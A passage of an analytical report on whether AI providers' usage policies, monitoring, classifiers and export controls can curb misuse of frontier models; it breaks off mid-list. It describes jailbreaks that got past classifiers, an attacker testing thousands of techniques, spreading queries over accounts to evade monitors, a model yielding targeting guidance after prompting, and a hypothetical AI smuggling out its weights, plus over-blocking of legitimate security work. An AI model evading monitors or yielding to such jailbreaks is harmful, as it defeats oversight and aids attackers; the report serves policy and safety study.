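# Can API usage policies alone govern the misuse of frontier AI? Usage monitoring, capability evaluation and export controls

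## How people reach frontier AI models and what counts as misuse

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. They write text and computer code, answer expert questions and increasingly carry out long computer tasks on their own. Most users don't have a copy of the model. They send requests over the internet to a provider, a company that runs the model on computers it controls and sells access to it, such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, or OpenAI, which makes the GPT models. Providers set usage policies, which are contractual rules on what customers may do with the model, and enforce them by blocking requests and closing accounts. Companies, governments and researchers disagree about how much harm these rules can prevent on their own, and their debate also involves usage monitoring, capability evaluation and export controls.

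In usage monitoring, a provider analyses traffic and account data, during use or afterwards, to find misuse. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do in a dangerous field such as biology or hacking, usually with some of its safeguards switched off. Export controls are laws that require a seller to get a government licence before sending listed goods, software or technology abroad or to foreign persons. Providers do most of the monitoring themselves, companies and government institutes both run evaluations, and only states can impose export controls.

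### Chips, weights and access

Developers train a frontier model on thousands of specialised chips, which process vast amounts of text and other data. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights, until the model's answers are good. Running the finished model also takes chips. Anyone who wants to control how people use frontier AI can therefore try to control the chips, the weights, or access to a running model.

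Chips are attractive to governments as a point of control because they are physical objects. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) gave four reasons in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Large-scale training needs so many chips and so much electricity that outsiders can detect it. Sellers can withhold chips from particular buyers. Officials can measure and verify computing power. A few firms dominate key steps of production, such as chip design and the most advanced lithography. Data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to withhold, because people can copy them without depriving anyone else of them. The weakness of controlling chips is that the company selling them does not see what people will later ask of the models that run on them. Sastry and colleagues also warn that some specialised models could be dangerous while needing little computing power.

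The weights of a leading model are a file that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to produce and very little to copy. Anyone who has the file can run the model and alter it. A developer can keep the weights private or publish them for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Once the weights are published, the developer cannot recall the copies, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Thieves could also steal private weights and run the model without any of the developer's restrictions.

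Developers can control access to a model because people can use it without having a copy. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, compared this control to a keycard that opens only certain rooms of a building. A model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use, and a developer can lend the tool while keeping the information. A developer who publishes the model instead cannot limit people to its good uses. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot from researchers at Microsoft, who worried about offensive output and so published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could do nothing with it until they found a substitute for that code online, and then they could use it without restriction.

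There are several levels of access between keeping a model private and releasing its weights. Some providers let the public use a model only through a finished application, such as a chatbot on a phone. Many offer an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive answers without the customer receiving the model itself. Some also let customers fine-tune a model through the API, which means training it a little more on their own examples, while the weights stay on the provider's machines.

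### The path of a request

Suppose a small software firm sells a tool that looks for security flaws in computer code. The tool contains no AI model. When a user uploads a program, the tool sends an AI provider a request containing the code and a question about it. Anthropic's public documentation is detailed enough to show what happens next.

The provider can act before the firm sends any request, by refusing to open an account or issue an API key, a secret string that identifies the firm. Each request then carries the key, and the provider rejects requests whose key it has cancelled. According to Anthropic's *API overview*, the company's servers match the key to the organisation that owns it and give every request its own identifier. They also limit requests per minute, tokens per minute (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and monthly spending. Anthropic says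 these limits are meant to prevent misuse and manage capacity.

Requests that pass these checks are then screened by classifiers, smaller AI systems that scan requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. They can block a request before the model writes anything. The firm's software then receives a normal reply labelled as a refusal, usually with the subject that caused it. The subjects listed in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* include cyberattacks, biological harm and the development of competing AI models. For some subjects, the customer can have another Claude model answer instead. The firm in the example should expect a few mistaken refusals, since Anthropic warns that harmless security work can trigger the cyber category.

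If the classifiers let the request through, the provider can still influence the response. It has trained the model to decline certain requests, and it can change the model's instructions during the exchange. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes adding instructions to steer the reply when a user seems to be producing spam or malware. The classifiers also keep running as the answer streams out and can stop it partway through.

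The answer then goes back to the firm, and the provider cannot see how it is used. The provider cannot tell from the exchange whether a person who learned of a security flaw went on to repair it or exploit it. It sees somewhat more when the model works as an agent, taking many steps towards a goal. In a common arrangement, the model replies with a command, the customer's software runs it on the customer's own machines, and the software sends the result back in the next request. The provider can read the command and the reported result but cannot inspect the machine.

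After a model has answered, stored records let the provider's staff and software look for patterns across many requests and accounts that no single request would reveal. The provider can then warn the customer or close the account. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page also describes working out who was behind the activity and passing the findings to governments and other partners. By default, OpenAI logs prompts, answers and the output of its classifiers for up to 30 days, or longer where needed to comply with the law or prevent harm. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company by default does not store API customers' conversations for most models, but it keeps them for 30 days for the Fable and Mythos models and keeps material flagged by its safety systems for up to two years. Both companies also offer approved customers zero data retention, under which the provider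 does not store requests and answers, with some exceptions.

Two common arrangements reduce what the provider sees. In the first, the provider's customer is the software firm, and the person who uploaded the code is the firm's customer. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* page advises firms to give each of their users an identifier, but lets them decide whether to pass it on, and asks them to scramble it cryptographically if they do. If a firm passes nothing on, Anthropic sees a single account with all the users' requests mixed together.

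The second is the sale of models through cloud companies. Claude is available on Amazon Bedrock, a service of Amazon's cloud company AWS, and AWS handles the data there. AWS may keep some of it to detect abuse without giving it to the model's developer, although certain models are available only to customers who let AWS share it. In such cases, the company that operates the service, and so acts as provider, is not the one that trained the model, and the two may hold different parts of the record.

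### The same request on a downloaded model

Now suppose the firm downloads an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek V4-Pro, and runs it on its own computers. The firm needs no account or key from the developer. No outside system classifies or logs its requests, and the developer cannot cut the firm off. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that monitoring, classifiers and user bans all require control over access, so developers can no longer apply them to everyone once the weights are public.

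The developer may have trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and the file includes that training, but whoever has the file can often undo it with further training. Websites that host models can delete a dangerous one. This hinders casual users, but a determined person can look for a copy elsewhere.

A company may also host an open-weight model and sell access to it. That company is then a provider, with the same powers over its customers that Anthropic and OpenAI have over theirs. But a customer who is turned away can download the same model and keep using it, if they can buy or rent the chips to run it.

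### Misuse and other kinds of harm

Misuse is harmful use of a model by a person or an organisation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that the system may work exactly as designed, and that the danger comes from what a human wants to do with it.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, separates misuse from other harms by who, if anyone, has bad intent. Its example of misuse is a hacker who uses an AI system to attack critical infrastructure. In an accident, nobody intends harm. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a line and cause a blackout because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. In misalignment, a model acts against the instructions or intentions of the people in charge of it, for example by giving them convincing answers that its own information shows to be wrong.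 Real cases can mix these types, as they would if a misaligned system recruited a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights.

A provider can also do harm with its own service without any customer breaking a rule, for example by searching customers' stored prompts for a competitor's business plans. Because usage policies bind customers, they do little to prevent an accidental blackout or a model departing from its instructions, and nothing to restrain the provider that wrote them.

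Shah and colleagues' definition of misuse adds the condition that the use goes against the developer's intent. This works for the case of the hacker, but it works badly when a provider and a customer disagree about whether a use is harmful, because the provider's view then prevails by definition. The broader definition leaves open whether the use is harmful.

### Who the users are

The people and organisations whose misuse worries providers and governments differ in what they lack, and so in what they want from a model.

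A lone novice has a harmful aim but little skill. Experts discuss biological weapons most, because what the novice lacks there may be knowledge, which a model could supply. The important measure is uplift, which is how much more the novice can do with the model than with a search engine, a textbook and the other tools available.

Bengio and colleagues list scams, fraud, blackmail and sexual images made without consent among the criminal uses of AI. Criminal groups often already know how to commit these crimes. For a group that runs scams, a model mainly saves labour, because the group can write to more victims in more languages with fewer people.

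A state agency, such as an intelligence service or a military hacking unit, has trained staff, money and time. It might use an ordinary commercial account under a false name, run an open-weight model on its own machines, or try to steal the weights of a private one. If a single provider refuses a request, that hinders the agency less than it would hinder a novice, because the agency has other ways to get the work done.

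A rival AI developer can train its own model on the outputs of another so that it acquires similar abilities, a practice called distillation. The developer can collect these outputs by sending a very large number of questions through an API, and each question may be harmless by itself. Shevlane described this practice in 2022 as model stealing and suggested query quotas as one defence. Distillation most obviously harms the provider. Whether it harms anyone else depends on what the resulting model can do and who gets to use it.

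Finally, a government may itself be the customer. It signs a contract under its own name and may say openly what it wants the model for, so the provider knows who the customer is. The difficulty is deciding which uses are acceptable, and who decides. Shevlane argued that controlling access could keep AI from governments that would use it for political repression. But if a provider tries this with its own country's government, it is refusing a customer that also makes the laws the provider must follow.

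## The argument that provider rules are enough

One argument for relying on providers is that they see the traffic, which government agencies normally do not, and can block a request or close an account within minutes, while a new law takes months or years. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. The company also enforces other terms, such as its rules on which countries it serves, so the total is a poor measure of how much harm the bans prevented.

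Providers can also repair a safeguard after release. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. By the end of the month Anthropic had trained a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also flags more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic could not have added the classifier to copies of the model if users had been able to download them.

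The same episode showed the harm a broad state restriction can do. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, and the public got Fable 5 back only on 1 July. More than 100 cybersecurity specialists had asked officials to lift the order, arguing in a letter reported by SC Media that defenders needed such models to find and fix flaws faster than their adversaries. They also wanted the government to intervene only to the "minimal extent necessary" for public safety, according to Defense One (2026).

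Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, describe a slower harm. Foreign customers learned that Washington could cut them off overnight, which gives them a reason to move to Chinese open-weight models that they can run without a provider monitoring their use. The Chinese company Z.ai released such a model the day after the order, and Graylin and Rosenwasser treat the release as a response. A day is too short to build a model, so the order may explain how Z.ai advertised it but not why Z.ai built it.

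### Structured access and later proposals

In 2022 Shevlane introduced the term structured access for letting people use a model without giving them what they would need to make an altered copy. This requires two sets of controls. Use controls limit who may use the model and for what. A developer who wants to keep a model out of medical diagnosis could remove medical texts from its training data or turn away customers who plan to diagnose patients. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from retraining the model or building a copy, because anyone who can do that can remove the use controls. Both sets work far better when the model stays on the developer's machines.

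Shevlane's early example was GPT-3, a text-writing model that OpenAI offered through an API. OpenAI generally allowed uses such as extracting keywords and forbade others such as spam. It judged sensitive uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case, and it could change the rules later.

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, point out that societies mostly punish harmful acts afterwards rather than control access in advance, because restricting a capability also hinders people with good uses for it. To judge whether a restriction is worth it, they multiply two ratios. The first is the total harm of the misuses divided by the total value of the legitimate uses. The second is the restriction's effect on misuse divided by its effect on legitimate use.

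Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has one misuse for every 1,000 legitimate uses, and that a misuse does 500 times as much harm as a legitimate use does good. If a filter stops 80% of misuses and 2% of legitimate uses, then for every 20 legitimate uses it blocks, it prevents harm equal to the value of 400, or twenty times the value it destroys. Switching the model off would prevent harm equal to the value of 500 legitimate uses but block all 1,000, destroying twice as much value as the harm it prevents. On these numbers, the provider's filter is much better than a broad ban. But if each misuse did 50,000 times as much harm as a legitimate use does good, the 20% of misuses that get past the filter would do ten times as much harm as all the legitimate uses do good, and switching the model off would be better.

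Providers also have options between a filter and a shutdown. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists blocking particular users, limiting how often people can query the model, removing features and prohibiting certain applications.

Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, written when Claude 2 and GPT-4 were current, combines several of these measures into a plan. It assumes, pessimistically, that users will keep finding jailbreaks. To guard against biological weapons, an AI company would leave sensitive biological data out of its main model and offer a second model that includes it, at a higher price and only to customers who prove their identity, for example with a passport. Several AI monitors of different designs would check each exchange, so that a single trick would be unlikely to fool them all. Human experts would read the most suspicious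 exchanges. The company would permanently ban anyone caught attempting a jailbreak or seeking a weapon, and would report those seeking a weapon to the FBI.

The individual monitors need not be very good for this to work. Redwood Research supposes that an attacker needs 100 answers and that the monitors have only a 5% chance of catching each dangerous query. The chance that they miss all 100 is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the provider catches the attacker 99.4% of the time. With ten queries, the figure drops to 40%. The calculation also assumes that each query has an independent chance of being caught, but an attacker with a prompt that reliably fools all the monitors would get through every time. Redwood Research acknowledges that the plan would fail in that case. It also expects that if more than 200 people tried, one might evade detection by chance. It therefore proposes that if the FBI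 had more than three open investigations into such attempts, the company would have to shut down the service or make the monitoring much more reliable.

Cybercrime is different because thousands of people already hack for a living, and a model mainly makes their labour cheaper. Redwood Research guesses that a provider might keep the damage below $100 million by holding criminal queries below 100,000, so it could fail to catch many more of them. But the provider probably could not remove hacking ability from its main model, and it might not be able to demand identity documents from every user.

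Later proposals put more weight on who the customer is. Shah and colleagues suggest checks modelled on the know-your-customer rules for banks, followed by monitoring to see whether a customer's queries match their stated purpose. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) describes a more ambitious system, in which software sorts each answer by subject, and a user who asks about, say, the surface proteins of a virus gets the answer only with a verified biosafety certificate. OpenAI already runs a similar programme for security work. Its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) describes the programme's principle as giving defenders broad access that grows with trust, validation and safeguards.

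### Four premises

The claim that provider rules are enough to keep misuse acceptably low depends on four premises:

1. The provider can tell forbidden use from permitted use.
2. It can identify its users and keep out those it bans.
3. Dangerous capability is not available elsewhere.
4. The provider is willing to enforce its rules, and answers to someone if it does not.

If a provider cannot tell uses apart, loose filters let harmful requests through and strict ones turn away legitimate customers. Asking customers for credentials helps, but the argument then depends on the second premise, because a certificate is of little use if the provider cannot tell whether the person typing is the certificate's owner. Providers do find some misuse, though what they miss is much harder to count. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted in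 seven areas, from surveillance to fraud.

If a provider cannot keep banned users out, its bans only delay them until they open another account. If the attacker in Redwood Research's example spread the 100 queries evenly over 20 accounts, the monitors would have a 23% chance of catching each account from its five queries. The provider would close four or five accounts on average, and the attacker would carry on with the rest unless someone noticed that one person controlled them all. Anthropic has described resellers that run large networks of fraudulent accounts, and in one of its cases an attacker worked for about three weeks with an API key stolen from another customer.

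The third premise has been in doubt for years. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) argued that API restrictions can be effective only while no public model is as effective and as easy to use. Once there is one, a determined user who is refused will switch to it. In November 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025* put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, and Bengio and colleagues found the open-weight models' safeguards much easier to remove. A provider with a lead of some months can still delay misuse, which gives defenders time to prepare.

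The last premise concerns motive, since a provider that is able to stop misuse may still leave a profitable customer alone. O'Brien and colleagues note that acting against a dangerous use can lose a company money, damage its reputation and cause it legal trouble, and that a cautious company may lose ground to competitors that do not act. Shevlane considered a related objection, that structured access concentrates power in companies with a commercial interest in selling, and replied that governments could regulate access decisions, much as they forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. Shevlane also argued that publishing a model does not solve the problem of power, because it leaves users free to do as they like but gives them no say over how others use the technology.

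That reply requires somebody outside the company to hold it to its rules, and for the most serious harms that will often be a government. According to DW, the US Commerce Secretary lifted the restrictions imposed by the June order after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for its models and report malicious activity, but warned that the department could reimpose them. Anthropic is therefore accountable to the government, but under terms that officials set out in a letter to one company. The episode also counts against the view that providers need no outside pressure, because Amazon's researchers found the bypass and Anthropic trained the new classifier after the government had acted. Anthropic responds that the bypass exposed only routine defensive work.

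### Useful, necessary or sufficient

People who ask whether provider rules "work" may have different claims in mind. The rules are useful if they reduce misuse. They are necessary if no mix of other controls could keep misuse acceptably low without them, and sufficient if they keep it acceptably low by themselves. Evidence for one claim often does little to support the others. The disrupted operations in Anthropic's threat report show that its rules are useful but not that they are sufficient, because the report does not include the operations that Anthropic missed.

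The largest providers do not claim that their own rules are enough. OpenAI runs a programme that gives vetted security professionals its most capable models. The application page, *Request Daybreak Access*, says that OpenAI does not expect its identity and use-case checks to prevent all misuse, and that they work in combination with other safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* objects to the June order but supports giving the government legal power to block unsafe releases. Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so it aims to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive and relies on monitoring to catch those that succeed. Even Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose export controls on models, want binding domestic regulation.

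The most careful attempt to show that safeguards can be sufficient comes from Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. They consider novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who try to cause large-scale harm. The yearly risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D the damage from a successful one, f(t) the distribution of how long people are willing to keep trying, and p(t) the chance of success after time t. The developer calculates R for a world without its AI assistant and for a world with the assistant and its safeguards. The difference is the risk that the assistant adds, and the developer releases it only if that risk is below a threshold chosen in advance.

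The calculation measures safeguards by the time they add. Someone who needs r answers and can get Q a day from a model without safeguards needs r/Q days. With safeguards, they need r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time they spend getting the answers past the safeguards. In an invented example, 100 answers at ten a day take ten days and evasion takes another 60, so the attacker needs 70 days to reach the same chance of success, and many will have given up by then. The developer estimates E(r) by paying people to attack the safeguards, and uses a separate test of how hard it is to open a new account to convert each ban into extra time.

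Safeguards can fail after release, so the developer keeps testing them and allows itself a month to respond. In one simulation, a jailbreak defeated all the safeguards at once and the risk took three months to cross the threshold, which left the developer enough time to respond. Clymer and colleagues call the simulation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It assumes a fixed number of attempts a year, although news of a working jailbreak might attract more people. They also leave open what to do about harms that take only a few requests or a few days.

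Their threshold applies to the risk that an assistant adds beyond what other tools already pose, so a provider's case is stronger when good alternatives exist, because its own model then adds little risk. Anthropic reasoned this way in June 2026, when it reported that weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found with the Amazon technique. This is a reasonable defence of releasing Fable 5, but it counts against the idea that provider rules can control misuse, since anyone Anthropic blocks can do the same work with Kimi.

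### A simple model of how much misuse the rules prevent

The share of misuse attempts that provider rules prevent is s × d × x. Here s is the share of attempts made through providers that enforce their rules, d is the chance that such a provider detects an attempt in time to stop it, and x is the chance that a blocked user gives up instead of trying elsewhere.

If s is 0.6, d is 0.9 and x is 0.5, all invented values, the result is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.27. Of 100 attempts, 40 never involve an enforcing provider, 6 get past detection, 27 move elsewhere after a block, and 27 end. A provider in this example could truthfully report that it catches nine out of ten attempts on its service, even though 73 of the 100 attempts go ahead.

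The table shows what happens when one factor improves by 0.1 and the others stay the same.

| Change | s | d | x | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 27% |
| More attempts go through enforcing providers | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 31.5% |
| Perfect detection | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 30% |
| More blocks end the attempt | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 32.4% |

An improvement of a given size helps most when it is made to the smallest factor, which here is x. A provider has the most direct control over detection, but improving detection further would help least in this example. A provider can raise x somewhat by reporting suspects to the police or warning other providers about them. It can do little about open-weight models, which lower both s and x, and it cannot make its competitors enforce their rules, which would raise s.

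Multiplying the three numbers treats them as independent, and they probably are not. Suppose that half of the 60 attempts through enforcing providers come from novices, whom the provider always detects and who give up nine times out of ten after a block. The other half come from experts, whom it detects 80% of the time and who give up one time in ten. The averages are still 0.9 and 0.5, but the provider now ends 29.4 attempts (27 by novices and 2.4 by experts), compared with 27 if the factors were independent. Stricter blocking may also raise d but lower s, by driving customers to open-weight models.

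The formula leaves out people who never attempt misuse because they expect the provider to catch them. It also counts the provider's rules as a complete failure when an attacker switches to a weaker model, even if the attacker then achieves less.

A bigger limitation is that it counts attempts rather than harm. Suppose that 99 of the 100 attempts would each do one unit of harm and the last would do 1,000. The provider prevents 93% of the harm if the 27 attempts it ends include the large one, and 2.5% if they do not. With biological weapons, where the main worry is a novice who lacks knowledge, the provider may well block the attempts that matter most. In espionage, the most dangerous attackers are state agencies, which are also best able to go elsewhere.

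## What usage policies forbid and how requests are blocked

A provider has to write down what it forbids and then recognise it in the traffic. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is by far the longest of the three leading providers' policies. Its current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page that tracks changes to company terms. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed eight days later. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is older and fits on a page.

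| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No designing, making or testing of weapons, or of software that aims or fires them | No development, procurement or use of weapons, conventional ones included | No clause that names weapons; bans on violence, terrorism and illegal goods |
| Cyberattacks | No malware; no search for vulnerabilities without the system owner's permission | No breach of another's system; no malicious or abusive cyber activity | No phishing or malware; no disruption of others' infrastructure |
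| Surveillance | No tracking of people without consent and no building of tools for it; no help in deciding whom to investigate or arrest | No unauthorised monitoring or profiling; no real-time biometric identification in public | No tracking or monitoring without consent |
| Influence operations | No fake personas, hidden sponsors or outlets that pose as independent | No election interference, political campaigning or lobbying; no impersonation | No deceptive impersonation; no deliberately misleading claims about democratic processes |
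| Exceptions | Tailored contracts for some governments; verification programmes for security and life-science work | Case-by-case approval of a partner and a use | Education, documentary, science and art, or a public benefit that outweighs the harm |

The same request can break one company's rules but not another's. An engineer at a lawful arms manufacturer who asks a model for help with missile guidance breaks Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules, but could argue that Google's permit the work. A party worker who openly drafts a leaflet for a candidate may break OpenAI's rule on campaigning, while Anthropic's rules would forbid the leaflet only if it deceived people about its content or source.

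Anthropic also forbids access from outside its supported regions, and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) limit developers and their users to available regions. OpenAI's usage policies contain no list of countries.

Many of these rules depend on facts that a request does not contain. Anthropic's rule on hacking allows a customer to scan a system for flaws only if its owner has agreed, but the code looks the same either way. A request for help tracking someone likewise does not show whether that person has consented.

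### Loss of access as the remedy

A usage policy is part of a contract, so it binds the people who accepted the provider's terms, and the provider enforces it. Anthropic's listed penalties are a warning, slower or limited service, suspension and termination. OpenAI mentions loss of access and unspecified other penalties, and lets users appeal. A provider could in principle sue for breach of contract, but it would need to identify the defendant and find a court with jurisdiction over them.

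Losing access to a model only affects customers who still need it. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic describes a consultant, probably based in Mali's capital, who used Claude to build a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, but the ban did not affect the finished platform, which runs on the agency's premises with a local model.

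Providers can also require customers to get approval in advance. OpenAI once reviewed customers' applications before launch. According to its policy changelog, it stopped making developers wait for approval in October 2022, and about two weeks later it stopped asking them to register applications, relying instead on automated and manual monitoring. In its latest revision, it restored prior approval for customers with national security, law enforcement or intelligence purposes and for companies that resell direct access to its models.

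### A customer that can retaliate

A government customer has powers that other customers lack, as Anthropic found in 2026. The company had a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. It had also been the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, which also reports the contract. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

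After the talks failed, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 27 February that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk. The department then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work.

The government relied on two statutes, Anthropic challenged each in a different court, and the courts disagreed. The statute at issue in California concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and on 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that a supplier enforcing its contract in good faith does neither. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) called the administrative record behind the government's actions "slim". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's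 *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that Lin also found that officials had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy.

The second statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled 2–1 that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but wrote that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the government's version of Claude after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court thought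 it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. The court also cited tasks that the model had refused, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems.

The exclusion from defence work therefore stands for now, though this ruling does not bar Anthropic from work with the rest of the federal government. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

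Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, the work that military suppliers do. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces the remarks. Anthropic's public policy does forbid both, but it also allows special terms for government customers. In the negotiations, Anthropic was insisting on only two limits, so Michael's complaint fits the public policy better than the disputed contract.

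The underlying disagreement is about who should decide which lawful uses are acceptable. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that the military faces operational uncertainty when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses. On the other side, seventeen former national security officials argued in a court filing, described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, that no company can promise safe products if any safeguard the department dislikes can lead to such a designation. Thayer has a point about reliability, since an army can't plan around software that may refuse a request. That would justify buying from someone else, but it is a much weaker reason to forbid contractors to use Claude in their defence work, which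 replaces the product and also puts pressure on the supplier to change its rules.

In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, OpenAI rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, and criticises other developers for relying mainly on usage policies in national security work. However, the principles OpenAI published in July do not categorically exclude help with targeting or offensive operations. They require people to make informed decisions about the type of target, the area, the duration and the other limits within which a system operates, but not to approve its every action. A rule against autonomous weapons can therefore mean different things at different companies.

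### From refusal to trusted access

Providers first enforce their rules against ordinary users by training the model to decline certain requests. This works best when the request is plainly harmful. In one case in its threat report, Anthropic found that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian developer of spying software, but its safeguards were less consistent when the individual tasks looked harmless. In another, Claude declined to write a report for users linked to Chinese security services but, after further prompting, produced guidance naming ten private citizens to target for "control".

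Classifiers separate from the model therefore check both the request and the answer, so a jailbreak that works on the model must also get past them. When a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic tells the user and passes the request to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Rerouting makes sense only where the weaker model's help is acceptable, because the user still gets an answer.

Some users need the stronger answer. In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 together with Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. The public could use Fable 5, while Mythos 5 went to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. A vetted defender and a member of the public can send the same request to the same underlying model and get different results, because the provider knows something about the defender that is not in the request.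 Customers can also apply for adjusted safeguards through Anthropic's two verification programmes, one for security and one for the life sciences.

OpenAI offers trusted access to governments as well as to the vetted security professionals in its Daybreak programme. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) names eight countries that joined its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme within a month, including Japan, Germany and Poland, along with EU institutions. The company also gave selected US and allied agencies that work on public health and biodefence access to a biology model, GPT-Rosalind.

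### The safety margin and who pays for it

In security work, Anthropic treats a request for a chain of software exploits as clearly harmful and a request to find vulnerabilities as ambiguous. Its classifier generally blocks both. The classifier also blocks requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this additional range of blocked requests the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

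The margin blocks harmful requests that the classifier would otherwise misjudge. It also limits what weak jailbreaks can achieve, because a user who gets slightly past the block reaches only tasks that are probably harmless. Anthropic classes the bypass that Amazon's researchers found as a weak jailbreak of this kind.

Mistaken blocks mostly affect people who do legitimate security work, because their requests look most like an attacker's. In a hypothetical example, a provider receives one million security requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A classifier that blocks 99% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones stops 990 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones. If the provider makes the classifier stricter, so that it blocks 99.9% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones, it stops nine more harmful requests and 39,960 more harmless ones, or 4,440 for each additional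 harmful request.

Under Anderljung and Hazell's proposed test, the wider margin is justified only if those nine requests would each, on average, do more harm than 4,440 legitimate requests do good. That could well be true of a request that helps bring down a power grid, but it is hard to believe of one that helps with ordinary spam. Rerouting makes the wider margin less harmful to defenders, who still get an answer from Opus 4.8. That answer may be just as good for a routine bug, but it will be worse for the difficult flaws that make the stronger model worth having.

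When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it published a block rate of over 99% for the new classifier. That rate is a poor guide to how the classifier would do against a new technique, because the company trained it to stop the technique in the Amazon report. Anthropic gave no rate for the additional false alarms, and nobody can work out the trade-off in the example above from a detection rate alone. Anthropic says that government testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

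Attackers also adapt. Anthropic describes an AI lab that wanted to copy Claude's reasoning and sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique. The great majority failed, but the lab built a larger campaign on the few that worked. These requests targeted safeguards other than Fable 5's security classifiers, but in both cases a high average block rate offers limited protection against someone who can easily test many techniques and reuse those that succeed.

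### A scale for jailbreaks

Since some jailbreaks will succeed, providers and governments need a way to decide which ones are urgent. Anthropic distinguishes a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks one specific behaviour, from a universal one, which unlocks a whole range of harmful behaviours. At the end of June 2026 it knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners it has begun to draft a common scale that scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

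1. **Capability gain**: how far the jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
2. **Breadth**: how many different offensive tasks the same technique works for.
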